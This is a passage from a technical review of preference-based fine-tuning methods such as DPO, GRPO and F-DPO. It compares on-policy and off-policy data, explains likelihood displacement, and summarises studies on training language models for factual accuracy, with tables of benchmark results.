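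The formula is hard to apply literally to long answers. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a reference probability of about $10^{-30}$, which makes the margin enormous unless $\gamma$ is correspondingly tiny. The researchers' bound on the error in this approximation requires a $\gamma$ that small, but they used 0.25, so the bound doesn't cover their experiments.

On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons and DPO won 28.9%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. The difference was much larger when Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference policy by training it to imitate rejected answers from 20% to 40% of the dataset, then trained on the remaining pairs with their correct labels. On AlpacaEval 2, after adjusting for length, DPO won 15% to 17% of comparisons and CPO won 24% to 28%. This is reasonable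 evidence that DPO recovers poorly from a bad reference policy. Yang and colleagues did not train with reinforcement learning from the same damaged policies, so the experiment can't show whether reinforcement learning would have recovered better.

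## Must the training examples come from the model being trained?

Comparison pairs may be unsuitable for a project for three reasons, and sampling the answers from the policy fixes only the first. The policy may be very unlikely to produce the answers. The two answers in a pair may differ in length, style or source as well as in the target. Or the labels may record a different target, as when a developer who wants accuracy uses pairs in which people picked the answer they liked better.

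### Answers that the policy would not produce

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared training methods on small artificial problems, synthetic language tasks and full-size language models. On-policy sampling helped most when the highest-reward answers were unlikely under the reference policy. Each round of training shifts the policy towards better answers, so the next samples include answers that were too rare to appear before. When good answers were already likely, imitating the better answers in a fixed dataset could work well. The on-policy methods' reward model was learned from the same fixed comparisons, so they had no extra information about quality.

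Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how recent the training answers need to be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers generated by a copy of the model, and varied how often they updated the copy to match the model being trained. In online training they updated it after every step, and in semi-online training after every 5, 10 or 100 steps. In offline DPO they never updated it, so all the answers came from the starting model.

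One set of runs used mathematics problems with known answers. A program checked each attempt, and DPO used pairs of one random correct answer and one random incorrect answer. The other set used 1,000 of people's requests to ChatGPT. A learned reward model scored the answers, and DPO used pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. GRPO used the program's checks or the reward model's scores directly. The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, and results on AlpacaEval 2 (judged by GPT-4) and Arena-Hard (judged by GPT-4o), all in per cent.

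| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Semi-online DPO, 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, 5 steps | not reported | not reported | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
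| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Updating the generating model at all made a large difference. On mathematics, updating it every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step, and DPO did about as well as GRPO. Less frequent updates let a developer generate and check many answers in parallel between them. On open-ended requests, updating every 100 steps was too unstable. Answers to these requests also grew longer during training because the reward model favoured length, so the researchers used length-adjusted reward to choose which version of each model to keep. The experiment covers only one starting model.

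### Training on one kind of task and testing on another

The same researchers tested how training on each task affected performance on the other. They used online DPO throughout, and GPT-4o judged both open-ended benchmarks.

| Trained on | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Open-ended requests only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
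| Open-ended requests, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then open-ended requests | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both in every batch | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training only on open-ended requests lowered mathematical accuracy by 12 points, and training on them after mathematics erased everything the model had gained from the mathematics training. Mixing the two kinds of task in each batch, with the verifier scoring the mathematics and the reward model scoring the rest, kept nearly all of the gain on each.

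More surprisingly, mathematics training improved the open-ended results of a model already trained on open-ended requests. Lanchantin and colleagues suspect this is because both benchmarks include some mathematics and coding prompts. The 78.8% is harder to interpret. That model saw 100,000 samples of open-ended requests in its second stage, whereas the model trained only on such requests used 1,000 prompts, so the extra data may account for the difference.

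### When another model's answers work better

All the answers in these experiments came from some version of the policy, even in offline DPO. The experiments compare recent answers with old ones and don't test answers from a different model. Several other studies from 2025 do, with mixed results.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO, using either the model's own answers or answers from the UltraFeedback dataset, which come from a variety of models. The same preference model labelled both sets. They also counted how often the preference model favoured the trained model's own answers over those from UltraFeedback. (Their printed formula for this share reverses the two counts, but their algorithm and conclusions require this reading.) The win rates below are from AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length.

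| Starting model | Before training | After UltraFeedback answers | After own answers | Comparisons won by own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 23% |
| Zephyr-7B, already trained on UltraFeedback answers | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 66% |

In each row, the better training set is the one whose answers won more of the comparisons. Developers can therefore use the comparisons as a test before training, which takes few resources. The test can be wrong, though. After Zephyr had first trained on its own answers, its answers won 58% of the comparisons, but the UltraFeedback answers still produced the larger improvement in the next round.

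*InCo-DPO* (2025) found a similar split. A base Mistral model improved more from training on answers by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than on its own, while instruction-tuned Llama-3 and Gemma-2 models did better with their own.

The quality of the chosen answers explains part of this. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan and colleagues sorted answers to UltraFeedback prompts into five quality levels. When the rejected answer was always from the worst level, improving the chosen answer from the second-worst level to the best raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen answer was always from the best level, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whatever the level of the rejected answer. Using the policy's own samples for 10% of the rejected answers raised the win rate by 4.9 points when the chosen answers were good, but by only 1.9 points when they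 were poor.

Quality explains only part of the difference. Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than the UltraFeedback answers but less varied. Training the original Zephyr on the Llama answers raised its win rate to only 13.5%, compared with 20.8% for UltraFeedback. After a first round on UltraFeedback, the Llama answers worked better, raising the win rate to 29.3%, compared with 23.8% for more UltraFeedback. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model benefits from variety early in preference training and from quality later.

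The type of task also matters. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, kept the algorithm and the scorer fixed and changed only the source of the answers. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on the model's own answers worked better for mathematics and coding prompts, by 5.7 and 7.0 points. UltraFeedback answers worked better for creative writing and personal recommendations, by 2.9 and 3.3 points. These scores are a judge model's preferences on parts of AlpacaEval 2, so even the mathematics result doesn't measure whether the answers were correct. An equal mixture of the two sources, with the same total number of pairs, did better overall than either one alone.

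These findings are easier to reconcile if we consider how often the policy produces good answers by itself. Suppose it gives a good answer 1% of the time. With eight samples for each of 1,000 prompts, about 77 prompts will have at least one good answer. Training on those makes good answers more common in the next round of sampling. Tajwar and colleagues found on-policy sampling most useful in this case. If the policy gives a good answer only once in a million attempts, the 8,000 samples will almost certainly contain none, and the developer needs another source of good answers. Phi-2 and the original Zephyr seem closer to this second case.

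The disagreement is also partly about terminology. Li and Khashabi count answers from the starting model as on-policy, while Lanchantin and colleagues call training on the same kind of answers offline. It can be true both that the policy's own answers suit mathematics and that old ones are worse than new ones. A decisive experiment would vary only the source of the answers while matching their quality and variety, and none of these studies does that.

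The examples needn't come from the model being trained (the policy). For a target that a program can score, the evidence favours starting with another model's answers if they score clearly higher than the policy's own, then switching to the policy's answers and sampling new ones as training continues.

### Pairs that differ in more than the target

DPO has no information about why one answer won. Pan and colleagues derived what it learns if the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, $p_w$ and $p_l$. The policy that minimises the loss is then

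$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_w(y \mid x)}{p_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This holds whether or not the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. An answer gains probability to the extent that it is more common among chosen answers than rejected ones, and any feature can produce that difference.

For example, suppose a noisy fact-checker supplies the labels, so that 60% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones are accurate. Suppose 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones are also long, and that length is independent of accuracy within each group. With $\beta$ at 1, DPO multiplies the probability of a long, inaccurate answer by 2.67 and that of a short, accurate one by 0.375, before rescaling. The policy therefore learns mainly to write long answers, although the developer wanted accurate ones.

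The developer can fix this by selecting pairs so that half of the chosen answers and half of the rejected ones are long. Length then cancels out of the ratio, and DPO multiplies every accurate answer by 1.5 and every inaccurate one by 0.67, whatever its length. The two answers in a pair can still differ in length, provided the longer one is chosen about as often as it is rejected.

The identity of the source model can have the same effect. If a strong model wrote all the chosen answers and the policy wrote all the rejected ones, the strong model's usual phrases, headings and opening lines also separate the two groups, and DPO reinforces them along with accuracy. Pan and colleagues tested a version of this, with fixed high-quality chosen answers and rejected answers from the current policy. They had predicted that DPO would behave almost like plain imitation of the chosen answers. On UltraFeedback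 prompts, DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2 against 35.8% for imitation, and 79.7% on GSM8K against 79.5%, so the policy was largely learning to write like the source.

Sampling both answers from one model removes this difference, but the chosen answers can still be longer than the rejected ones, because a scorer that favours long answers will tend to choose them. This happened in Lanchantin and colleagues' runs on open-ended requests. The most closely matched pair is an accurate answer and a copy with one fact changed, but almost identical pairs cause a different problem.

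### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied the problem Lambert describes, in which DPO makes even the chosen answers less likely. They call this likelihood displacement and define it as a fall in the chosen answers' average log-probability while the loss improves.

Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen answer a probability of 20% and the rejected one 10%. One trained policy gives them 50% and 5%, and another gives them 10% and 1%. Both have raised the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one fivefold, so with $\beta$ at 1 both have a loss of 0.18, down from 0.69. But the second policy gives 89% of its probability to answers outside the pair, up from 70%, and the loss doesn't control what those answers are.

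Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, such as the same solution worded differently. It is more dangerous for a target like mathematical correctness, because most possible answers are wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and links this to displacement.

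Razin and colleagues showed that the effect can occur even with short answers and small datasets. They trained models on one-token answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, on average over ten runs. Most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

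This happens because of how a language model picks its next token. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and every token in its vocabulary also has a list. The more closely a token's list aligns with the hidden state, the higher the token's raw score, and the raw scores determine the probabilities. A DPO update moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's. If those two tokens' lists are nearly the same, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may favour a token with the opposite meaning.

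An invented example with one-number lists shows this. Each token also has a fixed offset, which sets its starting probability. Training the model to prefer "No" (−1) to "Never" (−1.2) increases the hidden state, because −1 minus −1.2 is positive. The table shows the effect of increasing it by 2.

| Token | Its number | Change in raw score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
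| Never | −1.2 | −2.4 | 5% | 0.5% |
| No | −1 | −2 | 85% | 13% |
| Yes | 1 | +2 | 10% | 86% |

"No" is now about 25 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, so the loss has improved. The model nevertheless says "Yes".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states over the tokens of each answer. If $H_w$ is the sum for the chosen answer and $H_l$ the sum for the rejected one, their similarity score is

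$$H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

A higher value means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. The derivation assumes, for simplicity, that training can change each hidden state freely. In real datasets, the score still identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, but other similarity measures did not.

Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with the highest similarity scores prevented this.

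A common alternative is to add a loss term that trains the policy to imitate the chosen answers. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the chosen answers lost little probability in training runs with this term, although there was no run without it for comparison. In the refusal experiment, adding the term worked less well than removing similar pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues added it to online and semi-online DPO on mathematics and saw no benefit, because the chosen answers were losing little probability without it. Sampling new answers may itself offer some protection. If probability moves to a wrong answer, the policy starts to produce it, and the verifier can then put it on the rejected side of a pair.

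Changing the shape of the loss can also reduce displacement, but not every change does. Razin and colleagues saw displacement with IPO, even though IPO is designed to produce a finite gap. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) introduces the SquaredPO loss. In one comparison, 99.6% of chosen answers lost probability at every stage from the first measurement to the fourth under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. In another, the figures were 35.6% and 1.6%.

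These remedies can conflict with the advice to match pairs. Matching on length and source removes incidental differences between the answers, but an answer and its lightly edited copy may be too similar to train on safely. A developer can instead sample two separate answers from the same model, balance their lengths, and check during training that the chosen answers aren't becoming less likely.

### Pairs labelled for a different target

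Reusing an existing large preference dataset for a new target, such as correctness, can reinforce errors, because people sometimes prefer a fluent, confident answer to a correct one. For example, when asked for the capital of Australia, an assistant might give a polished sentence naming Sydney or the single word "Canberra". If a labeller in a hurry chose the sentence, DPO would make the false answer more likely.

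Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, correct such pairs with a method called F-DPO. They started with about 80,000 pairs labelled by people and by models, and had GPT-4o-mini mark each answer as factual or hallucinated (containing made-up or false claims). F-DPO swaps the two answers if the chosen one is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. If both have the same mark, it keeps the original preference. They also created false versions of factual answers and balanced the different kinds of pair, which left 45,000 pairs.

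F-DPO then puts extra weight on pairs with a factual chosen answer and a hallucinated rejected one. For these, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \lambda)\big)$$

where $\Delta_\theta$ is again the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the chosen answer. The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 100. If $\beta$ is 0.1, such a pair starts with a weight of almost 1 instead of DPO's one half. When $\Delta_\theta$ reaches 50, its weight is still 0.99, whereas DPO would have reduced it to 0.007. Yang and colleagues' CPO uses a margin in the same way.

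The table shows the share of answers to held-out prompts that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before training | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
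| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models less factual, which is good evidence that the original labels rewarded something other than factuality. F-DPO did better than DPO on all seven. But compared with the starting models, F-DPO improved Gemma-2-9B only slightly and made Gemma-2-2B worse, although Chaduvula and colleagues claim consistent gains.

Both parts of the method contribute. For Qwen2.5-14B, swapping labels alone reduced the rate from 8.0% to 3.6%, and the extra margin alone reduced it to 3.2%. The margin may work so well, even with the wrongly ordered pairs still in the data, because its sign reverses for those pairs. If the researchers applied the formula unchanged, the weight on those pairs starts at about 0.00005 when $\beta$ is 0.1, so the margin would remove them from training almost as effectively as deleting them.

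Swapping labels can also introduce a side feature. If labellers favoured the false answers because they were longer and more polished, the swapped pairs teach the policy to prefer short, plain ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-14B's answers matched the reference answers slightly less closely after F-DPO. The researchers attributed this to more cautious and concise writing.

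A bigger reservation is that GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training labels and graded the results, so a policy that learned to repeat its mistakes would score well, though its grades did correlate with human grades at 0.8 on a sample of answers. The multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA is a better check because it doesn't use GPT-4o-mini as a judge. There, Qwen2.5-14B picked the single correct answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. This supports a real gain for that model, though choosing a true statement from a list is easier than writing one. Also, because answers are labelled only as factual or hallucinated, a mostly accurate answer with one slip gets the same label as a complete invention.

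## How well does it work for factual accuracy?

Researchers have used preference-based methods to improve factual accuracy since 2023, so others have had time to revise and retest the early results. People can judge accuracy, but it takes them a long time. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) cite an estimate of about nine minutes for a professional fact-checker to check one model-written biography, and a cost of about $2,000 to check 505 of them. They replaced the fact-checker with a program and left DPO unchanged.

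### From claims to comparison pairs

Tian and colleagues collected ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, and six answers to each of 900 questions about medical conditions. They used GPT-3.5 to split each biography and answer into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951", and then scored the claims in two ways.

One method was FactScore, an existing method in which a small model checks whether the relevant Wikipedia article supports each claim. An answer's score is the share of its claims that the article supports.

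The other method needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim in a response into a question, the model answers it 20 times, and a program groups the matching answers. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group, and the response's score is the average over its claims. This measures confidence by repeated sampling rather than by training a model to state how confident it is. One flaw is that the largest group need not agree with the claim. If a biography calls Yo-Yo Ma a flautist and 18 of the 20 answers say that he plays the cello, the false claim still scores 0.9.

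Tian and colleagues used every pair of answers to each prompt except ties. This gave up to 45 pairs per person and up to 15 per medical question, for a total of about 13,000 pairs for each task. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-1 and Llama-2, first to imitate all the answers and then with DPO on the pairs. Llama-1 had generated all the answers, so the data were off-policy for Llama-2.

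The table shows the average number of true and false claims per answer about new people and conditions, as counted by FactScore, with the percentage of true claims in brackets.

| Model and task | Before DPO | DPO with Wikipedia labels | DPO with confidence labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.78 true, 12.16 false (56.8%) | 14.81 true, 3.75 false (81.2%) | 10.59 true, 2.94 false (78.3%) |
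| Llama-2, biographies | 12.19 true, 5.19 false (70.1%) | 17.06 true, 2.00 false (89.5%) | 11.31 true, 2.06 false (84.6%) |
| Llama-1, medical | 10.75 true, 6.31 false (63.0%) | 10.88 true, 4.50 false (70.7%) | 12.31 true, 6.88 false (64.2%) |
| Llama-2, medical | 11.75 true, 6.75 false (63.5%) | 12.53 true, 3.47 false (78.3%) | 11.41 true, 4.80 false (70.4%) |

With Wikipedia labels, both models made fewer false claims and more true ones on both tasks. Confidence labels also raised the percentage of claims that were true in all four cases, but by less, and in three of them the number of true claims fell. The method also worked on Llama-2-Chat, which had already been through RLHF, where training with Wikipedia labels reduced false claims per biography from 6.41 to 4.06 and slightly increased the number of true claims.

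The labels and these results both came from FactScore, so the models could have learned to score higher on it without becoming more accurate. To test this, Tian and colleagues paid people to check Llama-1's answers against Wikipedia. These checkers found that accuracy rose from 58.2% to 84.6% on biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% on medical questions, gains of about 26 and 18 points. The gains measured by FactScore were 25 and 27 points. Accuracy therefore improved on both tasks, but FactScore overstated the improvement on medical questions. Nobody made the same check for Llama-2 or for confidence labels.

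Fine-tuning also changed the style of the answers. GPT-4 judged the model trained with Wikipedia labels to be less conversational than the model before fine-tuning in 31 of 40 comparisons (77.5%) for Llama-1 and 21 of 32 (65.6%) for Llama-2. Sentences became simpler and more direct, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order.

### Raising the percentage by saying less

Suppose a model could include 20 claims in a biography. Ten of them each have a 95% chance of being true, and the other ten each have a 60% chance. If the model includes all 20, an average of 15.5 will be true, or 77.5%. If it includes only the first ten, an average of 9.5 will be true, or 95%. The shorter biography has a higher percentage of true claims, but on average it leaves out six true claims to avoid four false ones.

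An answer's expected percentage of true claims rises when it omits a claim that is less likely to be true than its average claim, even if the omitted claim is probably true. A policy that maximised only this score would give just the one claim to which it assigned the highest probability.

Llama-1's biographies moved in this direction with confidence labels, losing about three true claims and nine false ones. That may be a good trade for medical advice and a poor one for brainstorming, but the percentage is the same in both cases. The result for Llama-2 with Wikipedia labels must have another explanation, because its biographies contained more claims after training. Llama-2 had first been trained to imitate the weaker Llama-1, and Llama-2-Chat could produce 19 true claims per biography, so Llama-2 could probably have produced more true claims than it did when DPO began.

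### Facts that the model does not know

Biographies are an easy case because readers mainly want them to be accurate. General assistants also have to follow instructions, and human preferences for detailed answers can reduce accuracy. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied how to train for both instruction-following and accuracy.

In a pilot on biographies, Llama-2-7B got 39.1% of its claims right unaided and 55.4% when it could consult retrieved documents. But using DPO to train the model to prefer the retrieval-based biographies to the unaided ones lowered its accuracy to 23.5% and raised false claims from 22.0 to 34.9 per biography. When both answers in each pair came from the unaided model and were ranked by FactScore, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 41.6%.

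Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to unfamiliar facts. The trained model could no longer consult documents, but it had learned to write as if it could, so it invented the details. Better answers from another source can generally help a weak policy, but for factual accuracy the chosen answers also have to stay within what the policy knows. Llama-1's answers probably did little harm to Llama-2 because Llama-2 already knew most of the facts in them.

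Lin and colleagues ran their main experiment on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. In the standard recipe, they trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and then ran DPO on pairs of answers that the model itself had judged for how well they followed instructions. FLAME changes both stages. The model first sorts instructions by whether they call for facts, so that a story about a pig on the moon, for example, is not fact-checked. For factual instructions, supervised training uses the model's own answers instead of human ones. The DPO stage then adds pairs made up of the most and least accurate of four answers, leaving out pairs whose answers differ much in how well they follow the instruction.

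The table gives results on biographies, and the win rate against the standard recipe on general instructions.

| Training | Win rate | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on human answers | 27.1% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| The same, then instruction-following pairs (standard recipe) | 50.0% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| The same, then factual pairs only | 40.8% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% |
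| The same, then both kinds of pair | 51.7% | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9% |
| FLAME's supervised training | 29.1% | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5% |
| FLAME's supervised training, then both kinds of pair | 51.2% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |

Training for instruction following added an average of 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones to each biography. Training only on factual pairs removed errors but also some true claims, and it left the model less helpful than the standard recipe did. Full FLAME kept the win rate at 51.2% and produced slightly more true claims and 6.5 fewer false ones than the standard recipe.

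Most of that gain came from the supervised stage. With FLAME's supervised training and only the ordinary instruction-following pairs for DPO, 46.3% of claims were true, which accounts for 4.0 of the 5.6 points by which FLAME beat the standard recipe. Adding the factual pairs raised the share to 47.9%. This was still below the 49.5% measured before DPO, because longer answers brought in more errors.

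Accuracy stayed almost the same when every pair with a clear gap in accuracy was used, which gave about 5,100 pairs instead of 3,300. Sorting the instructions mattered more for helpfulness. When Lin and colleagues made factual pairs for all instructions, the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%, although accuracy rose by nearly 2 points.

FLAME also seems to learn when to be brief. When asked about a little-known actress, the standard model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while FLAME wrote a short one. FLAME still wrote at length about a much better-known actor.

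### Precision, detail and relevance

Lin and colleagues trained on fixed data. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO with reinforcement learning on answers the model generated during training. The study used reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, because they were making more factual errors than ordinary models. Across six sets of factual questions, an average of 44.7% of DeepSeek-R1's claims were true, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without this reasoning.

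They measured accuracy with VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims and checks them with web searches instead of Wikipedia alone. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason about facts, using its own most accurate answers. For DPO, they sampled ten answers to each of about 4,000 prompts and took the pair with the largest accuracy gap, if the gap exceeded 10 points and the answers' lengths differed by at most about 10%. Without the length rule, the chosen answers would usually have been the shorter ones, and DPO would have trained the model to write less.

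For reinforcement learning they used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If an answer has $T$ claims, of which $F$ have support, its reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu R_{\text{rel}}$$

The first term is close to precision, the share of claims that are true. The second rewards detail. In the third, $R_{\text{rel}}$ is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model and 0 otherwise, which discourages irrelevant answers. A badly formatted answer gets −1.

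Adding 1 to $T$ avoids division by zero, but it also slightly rewards detail. An answer with one true claim out of one scores 0.5, one with nine out of ten scores 0.82, and one with 27 out of 30 scores 0.87. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the second term adds another 0.10 when the number of true claims rises from nine to 27.

The table shows averages over the six sets of questions. A win rate below 50% means that GPT-4o usually preferred the original model's answers.

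| Training | Share true | True claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Supervised training only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| DPO on length-matched pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| GRPO, all three ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
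| GRPO, all three ($\lambda$ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Length matching worked as intended, since DPO increased the number of true claims. But the answers became less relevant, because a count of true claims includes claims that don't address the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes said that it had few details about him and then gave correct facts about immigration law. The reward for precision and detail produced the highest precision in the table but the lowest win rate.

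Chen and colleagues trained their main model to optimise precision and relevance, giving the detail term no weight. They attribute its advantage over DPO to both online training and the fuller reward, but the ablation suggests that the reward mattered more. GRPO without the relevance term won only 43.5% of comparisons, and adding that term accounts for 11 of the 17 points between DPO and the main model. The DPO pairs were selected without considering relevance, and a fair comparison would have included it.

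Online training also required a fast scorer. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel on 32 processors reserved for checking claims. They evaluated the results with the original version, which follows the same procedure with different models, but no person checked the answers.

GRPO with precision as the only reward did not make these models say less, perhaps because of the extra 1 in the denominator and the earlier supervised stage. A stricter reward does make models say less. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded an answer only if none of its sentences was unsupported or contradicted. If each sentence has an independent 95% chance of passing, a 10-sentence answer earns the reward 60% of the time and a 20-sentence answer only 36%, so the reward favours shorter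 answers.

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of answers with no unsupported sentences rose from 20.6% to 51.2%, but the number of factual sentences per answer fell from 19.4 to 8.6. Coverage, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the needed information an answer contained, fell from 0.36 to 0.16. Adding general terms for detail and relevance, modelled on Chen and colleagues' reward, raised coverage only to 0.22.

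A rubric for each question, listing the points that a good answer should cover, worked better. Wang and colleagues gave half the weight to the strict accuracy test, 40% to the rubric and 10% to relevance. Coverage rose to 0.46, above the original model's, and 38.2% of answers still had no unsupported sentences. A smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern, with a smaller gain in accuracy. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly includes recall in the reward, using verified facts that the starting model had already learned.

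### Preferences from several imperfect metrics

In summarisation, the source document contains all the facts the summary needs, so a metric can compare the two directly, but these metrics are unreliable. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) tested whether two weak metrics could produce good labels together.

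One metric measures how similar in meaning each summary sentence is to the closest sentence in the source. The other uses a model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. Their scores are on different scales, so averaging them would require weights. Ye and colleagues instead kept a pair of summaries only if both metrics scored the same summary higher. This discarded 27% to 37% of pairs.

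Suppose each metric picks the better summary 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The metrics will disagree on 32% of pairs, and when they agree they will be right 94% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. Ye and colleagues did not have people check the labels, so the evidence that the filter improved the labels comes from the trained models.

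The experiment covered four models, two types of text (news articles and Reddit posts) and two ways of making pairs, giving 16 settings. A third metric, AlignScore, measured how well the source supported the summaries. Training on one metric alone left the model below its starting score in 13 of 32 runs. Training on both metrics raised the score in all 16 settings, even with the contradictory votes left in. Removing those votes raised the score further in 11 settings and lowered it in five, with an average gain of about 1.5 points and changes ranging from a loss of 1.9 to a gain of 8.1. Removing contradictory votes therefore probably improved the labels, but adding a second metric improved the scores more consistently.

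The size of the gain depended heavily on the starting model. On news articles, the score of BART, an older model with 406 million parameters, rose from 61.9 to 86.6, while that of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose only from 82.5 to 83.2. RLHF on general human preferences for summaries instead lowered the scores of all three models tested, which again shows the importance of labels made for the target.

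Pairs of almost identical summaries worked well in this experiment, despite the risk that DPO makes both answers less likely. For BART on news articles, the most similar pairs gave a score of 86.6. Pairing a careful summary with a randomly sampled one gave 72.0, perhaps because the difference was too easy to learn.

When GPT-4o-mini compared overall quality, it preferred the starting model's summaries in seven of eight cases. Its stated reasons were mostly that the trained models had left out more detail. Some of the improvement in precision had again come from leaving content out.

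### Independent tests

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) is the first independent reproduction study of five methods, including FLAME and Chen and colleagues' online reward. It did not fully reproduce the results of any of them.

They retrained FLAME at its original size, using substitutes for reward models that Lin and colleagues had not released. The retrained model beat the standard recipe on biographies by 2.6 points, compared with the published 5.6. But it won only 37.7% of comparisons on general instructions, compared with the published 51.2%, so the more accurate model was in fact less helpful. The substitutes and a newer judge model may explain some of the difference from the published results.

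Amatya and colleagues also trained all five methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on the same questions. The table shows the average share of supported claims.

| Model | Biographies | General factual instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| Chen and colleagues' reward | 34.2% | 62.4% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. But after the researchers removed irrelevant claims, Chen and colleagues' method did slightly but significantly better on biographies, on a measure that combines precision with the number of supported claims.

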